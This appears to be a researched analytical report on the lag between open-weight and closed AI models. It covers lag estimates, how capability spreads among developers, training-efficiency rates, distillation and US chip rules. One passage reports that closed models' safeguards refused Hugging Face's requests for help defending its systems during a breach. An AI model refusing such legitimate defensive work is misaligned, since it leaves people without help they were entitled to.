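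Epoch found a similar lag in a very different field. Its furniture test requires models to reason about 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, seven months of progress amounted to about 36 percentage points. When progress is this fast, an open model can be only months behind and still fail at much of what the best closed model can do.

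### The estimates side by side

| Who | Period covered | Test type | Rule | Lag | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME | To 2024 | General performance | Wait for an open model to match a closed one | About 12 months | Not given |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Average over score levels; statistical ties count | 3.5 months | Varied, at times zero |
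| AISI | Two years to December 2025 | Outside data | Not given | 4 to 8 months | Down |
| Stanford HAI | May 2023 to March 2026 | Human votes | Score gap on the same date | 49 points; no lag given | Down to August 2024, then up |
| Artificial Analysis | April 2025 to April 2026 | Intelligence Index | Score gap on the same date | 6 points; no lag given | Down from 13 points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | To spring 2026 | 17 benchmarks | First model past each score threshold | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private | Up since January 2025 |
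| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two private | Closest earlier model | 8 months | Roughly steady |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | Average over days; statistical ties count | 4 months (6 without ties) | Slightly up, but the method changed |
| yaroslavvb | To June 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.1 | Release day; equal or higher score | 3.4 months | Down from 9.8 |
| CAISI | June 2026 release | General and cyber benchmarks | Closest earlier model | 6 months general, 4 cyber | Down, but the tests changed |
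| AISI | January 2025 to June 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | Closest earlier model | 4 to 7 months | Down from 6 to 10 |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | To September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Fitted trends | 4.4 months | Not given |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture photographs | Not given | About 7 months | Not given |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | Date the closed frontier had the same score | 6 to 7 months | Not given |

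### Which disagreements are real?

Several of these figures differ because they measure different things. The 16 months for Llama 3.1 405B is how long users of open models waited for GPT-4's abilities, while the gap of zero compares that model with the newest closed one. AISI's four months for short tasks and seven for a long attack measure different skills. Its July figures and Epoch's October cyber estimate are also from different dates, when different open models led.

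Some comparisons are between countries rather than between open and closed models. In March 2026, the best American model on Arena led the best Chinese model by 39 points and the best open-weight model by 49. The two gaps differed because the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, did not have open weights. CAISI's usual eight-month figure also compares American models with Chinese ones, although the model it tested, V4 Pro, is open-weight.

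yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2's lag in general ability at 3.4 months and CAISI put it at six, although both asked which earlier closed model it equalled and counted from the same release. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference must come from the tests and how each index combines them. Epoch's stricter average of six months for early 2026 and Kimi K2.6's 153-day lag are both closer to CAISI's result. A general lag of five or six months in the first half of 2026 therefore fits the evidence better than a lag of three months.

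Analysts also disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since January 2025. The Artificial Analysis series and AISI's cyber tests show a fall, the study of 17 benchmarks and the Arena votes show a rise, and Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks was flat. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. R1 made the lag unusually short, so a trend that starts there is likely to rise, while one that starts in the second half of 2025 is likely to fall. In Epoch's scores, the lag lengthened after o3 and GPT-5, then shortened with Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. The 9.8-month peak on the Intelligence Index is the hardest result to fit into that history. Raschka's figure of 93 days for December 2026 would continue the recent fall, but it comes from another index and can't be joined to Epoch's series.

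## How many developers reach a new level of capability, and how soon?

The lag depends only on the best open-weight model at the time, so it doesn't measure how many developers can build one as capable. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the American chipmaker Nvidia released another, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Closed models had first passed GLM-5.2's level seven months earlier and Nemotron's level 14 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The lag would have been the same if Nvidia had matched GLM-5.2 or released nothing.

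### The wait for the k-th developer

A better measure of spread fixes one level of capability, c, and follows developers as they reach it. The clock starts on the day the first closed model reaches the level. Each developer then counts once, on the day it releases its first open-weight model at that level or above. The wait for the k-th developer is

W_k(c) = (date the k-th open-weight developer reaches c) − (date the first closed model reaches c).

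W_1 is the forward-looking lag measured from the day the level was first reached. W_5 − W_1 is the time the level takes to spread from the first open-weight developer to the fifth. Either can change without the other.

Epoch AI hasn't published figures for how long developers take to reach a given level of capability, so the ones here are a new calculation from the scores in its May 2026 study. They count days from 25 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first closed model to reach 145 ECI points, with a score of 145.07. Alibaba was the first open-weight developer to follow, on day 122, with a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. DeepSeek reached the level on day 188 with V3.2-Exp, and Moonshot on day 226 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Z.ai's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 came out in February 2026, on days 323 and 324. The first open-weight developer therefore took four months to reach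 the level, and the fifth took nearly seven months longer.

Some closed developers also took several months or more to pass 145. OpenAI passed it on day 22 with o3 and o4-mini, but xAI did so on day 106 with Grok 4. Anthropic followed on day 188 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same day as DeepSeek and two months after Alibaba. Meta took 379 days.

Some waits may be slightly too short, because a company can announce a model before it publishes the weights. The Japanese technology site @IT, reporting on an analysis by RedMonk, puts this delay at 10 to 14 days for most Chinese models. Other waits may be too long, because a developer may have crossed a line earlier with a model that has no score in Epoch's May table, such as Z.ai's GLM-4.5 or MiniMax's M2.

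### How small differences change the order

Alibaba's lead over Anthropic is weakly supported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, scored 144.7, just 0.3 points below the 145 line. The uncertainty ranges of all five open-weight models that crossed 145 also extend below it. The next table shows how the results change when the line moves by one point, and when Epoch re-estimates the scores with more data. The numbers are days since the first closed model reached the level.

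| Level and edition of scores | First closed model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144, May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alibaba, 122 | DeepSeek, 188 | Moonshot, 226 | Z.ai, 272 | MiniMax, 324 |
| 145, May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alibaba, 122 | DeepSeek, 188 | Moonshot, 226 | Z.ai, 323 | MiniMax, 324 |
| 146, May 2026 | o3 and o4-mini | DeepSeek, 229 | Moonshot, 286 | Z.ai, 301 | MiniMax, 302 | None after 407 |
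| 145, September 2026 | o3 and o4-mini | Moonshot, 204 | DeepSeek, 229 | Z.ai, 301 | MiniMax, 302 | Alibaba, 363 |

In the September edition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 144.6, below the threshold of 145, so the count starts 22 days later, with o3 and o4-mini. Alibaba's model fell from 145.8 to 144.8, which moves the company from first place to fifth. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored 144.99, and missing the threshold by 0.01 points adds 63 days to DeepSeek's wait, because the company's next scored model didn't come out until December.

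The results also depend on which models are classified as open. Epoch's table doesn't show whether the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, a hosted model from February 2026, are public. Counting it as open would put Alibaba fifth in the last two rows, on day 306.

Nobody should therefore read much into which company came first. The first wait ranges from 122 to 229 days across the four rows, partly because of luck in the scores. The fourth wait is steadier, at 272 to 323 days. An analyst who reports a wait should test a point on either side of the chosen level and give the range.

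### Has the spread become faster?

The next table takes all its scores from the September edition so that levels can be compared. That edition doesn't show which models have open weights, so the classification follows the May table. For models that are newer or unlabeled there, it relies on what is known of their release.

| Level | First closed model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
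| 125 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Alibaba, 451 | Meta, 497 | Mistral, 498 | Microsoft, 639 | DeepSeek, 653 |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Microsoft, 175 | DeepSeek, 189 | Google, 265 | Meta, 289 | Alibaba, 312 |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek, 162 | Moonshot, 207 | Alibaba, 220 | OpenAI, 231 | Z.ai, 287 |
| 145 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Moonshot, 204 | DeepSeek, 229 | Z.ai, 301 | MiniMax, 302 | Alibaba, 363 |
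| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Z.ai, 243 | Moonshot, 256 | Thinking Machines, 342 | DeepSeek, 358 | Alibaba, 360 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Moonshot, 217 | DeepSeek, 232 | Alibaba, 234 | None by 2 August 2026 | None by 2 August 2026 |

New capability levels spread much faster among open-weight developers after GPT-4. Five developers took 653 days to reach level 125, but only 312 days to reach 130. The pace has not clearly improved since. Five developers took 287 days to reach 140, and 363 and 360 days to reach the next two levels.

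The rows aren't equally demanding. An open model had to match GPT-5's score to reach 150, but it could reach 140 with a score nearly three points below o1's. Lowering the 150 threshold to 148 shortens the wait for the first developer from 243 days to 173 and for the third from 342 to 260, but the wait for the fifth stays at 360. A small change also affects the row for 140. DeepSeek's R1 missed that level by 0.3 points, and lowering it to 139 would shorten DeepSeek's wait from 162 days to 34, though the wait for the fifth developer would still be 287 days.

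The last row suggests that capabilities may be spreading faster, since three developers reached 154 within 234 days. They reached it within 17 days of one another in July and August 2026, and only two of them would count if the threshold were 155. No fourth or fifth developer had yet reached 154, so it is too early to compare those waits with the older ones.

### What a count of developers can hide

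Analysts more often report how many developers have passed a level by a certain date. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) reported that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index, up from two in early June. The six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), SpaceXAI (54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51).

Only Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have open weights, so the number of open-weight developers above 50 rose from zero to two. Two of the six laboratories scored only slightly above 50. If the threshold were 52, four laboratories would qualify, and Moonshot would be the only open-weight developer among them. Google is not among the six, although its Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GLM-5.2 on Epoch's September scores, 154.6 to 152.0. Three of the four laboratories that have passed 50 since June did so within about a week,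 so the increase may be less of a trend than it looks.

A score of 50 also no longer marked the same level of capability, because Artificial Analysis had changed its index since April. In April, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all had open-weight models above 50. A chart that combined scores from the two versions would make these developers appear to have lost a capability that their models still had.

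Even without such revisions, a rising count is weak evidence of acceleration. Models stay released, so the number of developers past a fixed level can only go up. A fair test compares counts the same length of time after a closed model first reached each level. One year after GPT-4 came out, no open-weight developer had reached 125. Within a year of the first closed model at each higher level, six had reached 130, five had reached 140 and five had reached 145. Five had reached 150 a few days before the year was up. By this test too, the large improvement came early and the pace has been steady since.

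### From data centers to a single graphics card

Capability can also spread to people with less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared models of up to about 33 billion parameters with the leading closed models on two sets of exam-style questions, the Intelligence Index and human votes.

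On the Intelligence Index of the time, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024 and its o3-mini 55 in January 2025, so the small model was six to eight months behind. Epoch warned that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to October 2026, includes no later study of consumer hardware, but Epoch's September scores allow a rough check. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026, is only slightly larger than the biggest models in the 2025 study, and a compressed version fits on one consumer graphics card. It scored 145.03, a level that closed models had first passed 363 days earlier. That lag is at the slow end of Epoch's range, but a single score can't establish a slowdown. The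 model's uncertainty interval, 142.1 to 148.1, allows for a lag of anywhere from 8 to 16 months.

Some practitioners expect a longer wait than Epoch's finding implies. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Closed models passed that level on Epoch's scale in November 2025, so on this forecast it would take about two years to get from the closed frontier to a gaming computer. Extending Epoch's finding forward would have put it there by the end of 2026.

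The best open-weight models are now far too large for such machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and @IT describes running it locally as impractical. Most people can use it only through a hosting company, as with a closed model, so the price of access matters more to them than the size of the download. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmark costs over time, found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Open-weight models aren't always the cheapest option. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.32 for GLM-5.2, compared with $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1, two closed models with the same score.

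### How independent are the developers?

Each company counts as a separate success in the waits above, even though some companies build on each other's models. Nous Research made Hermes 2 Theta by training Meta's Llama 3 70B further, and DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs. A developer who starts from someone else's weights has shown much less ability than one who trains a model from scratch. Epoch AI doesn't describe any of the models behind those waits as derivatives of this kind, but it gives no description for many of them.

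Published methods and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) link developers in ways that are harder to see. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission, according to @IT. These accusations don't establish how much distillation contributed to any one model. But if several developers did rely on the same closed models, their reaching a new level within a few months of one another would partly reflect that shared source rather than independent progress.

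How much a shared source matters depends on the purpose of the count. A company that wants a choice of suppliers has five, even if they all learned from the same source. But in a forecast of how many developers would keep up if closed laboratories blocked access to their outputs, those five could count as little more than one.

The first open-weight developers to reach each level have also become mostly Chinese. Of the first five, two were Chinese at 125 and at 130, four at 140, all five at 145 and four at 150. All three that had reached 154 by early August 2026 were Chinese. Microsoft, an American company, was the first to reach 130 with open weights. The first American open-weight developer to reach 145 was Thinking Machines, 455 days after o3.

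RedMonk also found that the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 were almost all Chinese, with Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron among the few exceptions. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through measures that include a state fund of about $8 billion. These four companies account for most of the entries in the later rows of the table, so a single policy change in Beijing could affect nearly all of them.

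In July 2026, the US government suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo has since made the field a little less dependent on China.

### Reaching a level and being used

A model can match the frontier without many people using it for work. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points of o1 after 34 days, one of the shortest gaps in Epoch's data. Yet Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they think can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast is a reasonable warning against treating a benchmark score as a sign of adoption.

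RedMonk argues that use depends more on whether a model is good enough for practical work than on its distance from the frontier. It suggests the Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard. By that standard, open-weight models became good enough five to eight months later, in April 2026 or July at the latest. The estimate is a range because "good enough" has no precise definition.

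A rapid rise in the use of a group of models doesn't show how many developers can build them, since one popular model could account for most of the rise. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens that businesses processed through OpenRouter in early 2025 and 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a report by the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence that RedMonk cites. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many different models. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the 63% is the share for Chinese models, not for open-weight ones.

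Download counts don't reliably measure how much a model is used. A company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while thousands of others download it, try it briefly and never use it again. The concentration of downloads on a few popular models also doesn't show how many other models are equally capable.

People also choose open models for reasons that capability scores don't measure. When attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company asked leading closed models for help with its defense. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead.

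## What lets other developers catch up, and are those causes getting stronger?

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power than the closed labs they follow. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More computing power usually produces better models, so a company with a tenth as much as the leader needs other advantages to stay only months behind.

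### Why following costs less than leading

A leading laboratory has to discover which ideas work, and it spends money and computing power on ones that fail. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments and other research, and less for final training runs. A follower can skip some of this research because it knows the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there.

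After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and its speculative figure for o1 is ten times as high. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to reproducing the system, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, within seven months. The copy scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. Cloutier and colleagues describe a similar cycle in each era of language models, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and replicate it.

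Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. An advantage narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, but the leading laboratories also read what open developers publish, and they can pay more for researchers. A follower who learned a leader's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for compute-heavy research.

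Followers don't seem to invent faster either. DeepSeek has developed methods that save a lot of computing power, but Google and OpenAI developed the transformer (the design behind modern language models), the scaling laws that guide training budgets, and reasoning models. Some of these advances save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, which favors the companies with the most chips.

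### How fast does the computing requirement fall?

Followers also gain by waiting, because chips become cheaper and better methods reduce the computation needed for training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes both effects. It cites Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 43 overall, or 1.7 a year.

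Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached. At a rate of 3 times a year, developers need a third of the original computing power after one year and a ninth after two. Frontier progress measures how much new methods improve the best models. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leaders' models.

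Ho and colleagues estimated the rate with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's ability on their scale and F is the number of operations in its training. The number k is the benefit of more computing power, and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta had trained all the models in a generation the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

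By these figures, ten times the computing power is worth about 9 ECI points, and a year of better methods is worth about 7. A developer with the leader's methods and a tenth of its computing power should therefore trail by about 9 points, close to the 8 points Epoch AI measured for open models in early 2026. The match may be luck, because estimates from the three Llama generations range from 7 to 11 points. Their estimated rates of progress also range from 4 times a year with Llama 2 to 20 times with Llama 3.1, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times.

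A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found higher rates with a more direct method. For every fifth score from 5 to 60 on the Intelligence Index of the time, the researcher picked out the models that had reached it with less training than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast the required training fell. Between March 2023 and September 2025, it fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median of the twelve scores, and by a factor of about 60 in an average weighted toward the scores with the best data.

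Two of Alibaba's models illustrate the method. The company trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, an eleventh as many. If that pace had lasted a full year, the number of operations needed would have fallen by a factor of 47.

### The dispute over 16 to 60 times

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method. They found a median rate of about 10× a year, but the rates for different levels of ability ranged from 2× to 400×. They put the result in an appendix because they had little data and considered the method unreliable. The MIRI researcher answered that their main estimate relied on even less data, since k came from only 12 Llama models.

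They also disagreed about whether to include distilled models. Ho and colleagues left these out of their main estimate because a distilled model's training total doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. The MIRI researcher kept them in because developers who are catching up do learn from existing models. Including them is better for predicting when open models will catch up, though it only changed Ho and colleagues' estimate from 6× a year to 5×.

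Critics of the higher figures pointed out that the rates for single score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so a few unusual models could dominate the average. If the first model to reach a score was trained inefficiently, a later model that matches it will make progress look faster than it is. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that naively extending this gain over a whole year would give progress of 5^12, or 244 million, times. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the MIRI researcher's result. The researcher removed both, which lowered the average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

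Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make it easier to match an old score than to match the ability it was meant to measure. The researcher acknowledged these as important limitations but did not correct for them.

The critic also pointed out that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. A reasoning model uses more computing power for each answer, so it may need less training without being cheaper overall. The researcher replied that reasoning is an algorithmic advance, as the transformer was. That reply is fair if the question is who can build a model of a given ability. But the critic is right that training is only part of the cost for a company that must also pay to run the model for millions of users.

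By the end, the two disagreed less than their starting positions suggested. For the year to September 2026, the researcher forecast a 20-fold fall in the training needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, and the critic a 13-fold fall. The critic agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

### Lower estimates, and the price of open models

Several other estimates are close to 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI finding that the requirement halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and a guess of about 4 times by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also lists the estimate of 3 times from *The Price of Progress*, based on what users pay to run models.

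In that study, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson looked at open-weight models separately because any hosting company can offer them, and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score with the best-value open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 4.7 on a mathematics test. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, the factors were about 3.2 and 3.3. Prices fell faster when closed models were included, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

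This trend is in the cost of using a model, so it doesn't show how the cost of training one has changed. *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. For a developer trying to catch up, running a model that matches last year's best therefore gets cheaper, while running one that matches this year's best gets more expensive.

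| Source | What became cheaper | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older figure | Training | 2.8 | Not given |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models, cheaper chips excluded | About 3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Training | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI researcher, median | Training | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |
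| MIRI researcher, weighted average | Training | About 60 | 2 to 30,000 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. With distillation, catch-up is probably faster than 3× per year, but the data don't support a more exact figure.

### What 3 times and 60 times a year mean for a follower

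Suppose a leader reaches a new level of capability, and a follower has a tenth of the computing power the leader used. The requirement falls by a factor of r each year, and the follower's supply grows by a factor of g. The follower can match the leader once the two effects together amount to a factor of ten, which takes

ln(10) / (ln(r) + ln(g)) years.

The table shows how long a follower waits if its computing power stays the same (g = 1) or triples every year (g = 3), not counting the time needed for training and testing.

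| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait with constant computing power | Wait with computing power tripling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

The general lag in the first half of 2026 was about five or six months. If followers had a tenth of the leaders' computing power and tripled it every year, training efficiency would have to improve 33-fold a year to produce a six-month lag. If they effectively had a third of the leaders' computing power, a 3-fold improvement a year would be enough. Distillation could make up that difference. The gap in the training of any one model may also be smaller than tenfold, because that figure compares the spending of whole companies. We therefore can't tell from the measured lag which estimate of efficiency gains is right.

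Under this formula, even at 60 times a year, the lag stays the same from one year to the next as long as r, g and the leader's advantage don't change. These causes are getting stronger, and the lag can shrink, only if the requirement falls faster than before or followers gain computing power relative to the leaders. There is little sign that the requirement is falling faster. When the MIRI researcher used only data from July 2024 onward, the median was 17 times a year, almost the same as for the whole period.

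### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger model's answers, many of which it could not have produced itself. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, but outsiders usually see only the text.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It attributed at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges in September and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

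Chinese companies have denied such accusations or declined to comment, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. GSMinfo also cites a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements. The review concluded that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American models.

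Published experiments give a rough idea of the possible gain. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on output from R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 94% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA Diamond. Small models can evidently pick up a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge. The training took only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a small fraction of what Anthropic's figure implies for MiniMax.

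The evidence about distillation's effect on general ability is weaker. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, although the smaller one does much worse on some benchmarks. From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power several times more effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

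There is no good estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag, because the examples measure savings in data or model size, and nobody knows exactly how these translate into computing power. Followers also can't get every capability through distillation. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that strong reasoning also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

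### Closed laboratories make distillation harder

The closed labs have made their models' outputs less useful for training other models, a practice called distillation. They hide the full reasoning behind an answer, so other developers get the answer without most of the steps that led to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also acted more aggressively against distillation since September, and Anthropic described stronger defenses in October.

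Chinese developers say that American models give shallower answers to requests that look like distillation, or pass them to a weaker model, according to SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*. One researcher suspects that the newest models also use unusual words that help identify any model trained on their answers. Employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information that distilling the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible.

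If distillation matters a lot, models trained after September should fall further behind. The first results don't show this. Raschka found a shorter release-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November than for Kimi K3 in July. But Moonshot may have collected much of the training data for K3.1 Pro before the defenses improved, so the next generation of models will be a better test. An estimate from inside DeepSeek that blocking distillation completely would widen the gap to nine months rests on one unnamed source.

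### Chips and rented computing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the computing power of two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, is growing faster than the world's total. If a leader's computing power rises from ten times a follower's to twenty times, the follower's wait in the formula above grows by 30%, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress. The leaders' advantage may grow more slowly within a few years, because once they use a much larger share of the world's chips, their supply can't keep growing much faster than chip production.

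In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the capability gap had held steady because the overall gap in computing power had not changed much. It thought the Chinese–American capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and Chinese factories can't quickly make replacements.

Chinese companies could still rent advanced American chips in data centers abroad. According to The Information, such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required a license to supply American chips to a foreign data center if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

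An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which training might use 40%. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of R1, a model from January 2025, and more than four years for a training run ten times as large. That limit is enough for research and small models, but far too low for training a new flagship model.

The rule is too recent to explain any change in the lag up to early December. Existing providers have 90 days to comply, until mid-February 2027. Some companies have already reacted. Moonshot has pulled out of a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to SBS News.

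Reports of delayed models need the same care. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until 2027. If Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date. One of the sources partly blames the defenses against distillation. Another possible reason is the model's size, since GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case. All these statements come from unnamed insiders.

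Chinese developers are turning to domestic chips in response. The chief executives of MiniMax and Alibaba announced such plans in November, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory speed also limits AI work, but the difference there is smaller, about fivefold. Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but US export controls also keep SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from getting the best manufacturing equipment.

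### Companies that open or close their models

Open models can also fall further behind because a company keeps its next model closed, even if its ability to build models hasn't declined. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favor of open models. By April 2026, Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next generation of models private at first and release open versions "eventually". Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others, and its Qwen 4 is available only through an API.

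Baidu had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1. Decisions like this depend on business strategy and government policy, so they can't be predicted from past trends in computing power or training methods.

The chip rule is not aimed at American developers of open models, such as Amazon and Thinking Machines, so they would matter more if Chinese developers slowed down. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the pace of progress in the best open models would depend largely on whether American companies kept publishing theirs.

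## How much of the apparent catching up comes from the benchmarks?

Open models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, than on private ones. In the 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, they lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Contamination could produce such a difference. If test questions or answers are in a model's training data, the model can reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. Benchmark tuning could have the same effect, because training a model for the kinds of task in a known benchmark can raise its score more than its general ability. Both can happen without any intent to cheat, since test questions spread across the web and developers like to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

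Closed developers do these things too, so the practices make open models look closer than they are only if open developers benefit more. The 17-benchmark study suggests that they probably do, because large closed labs probably have more varied data and more business customers who give feedback from real use, and may care less about benchmark scores. It therefore predicts an even longer lag on real work than on private tests, but calls this speculation.

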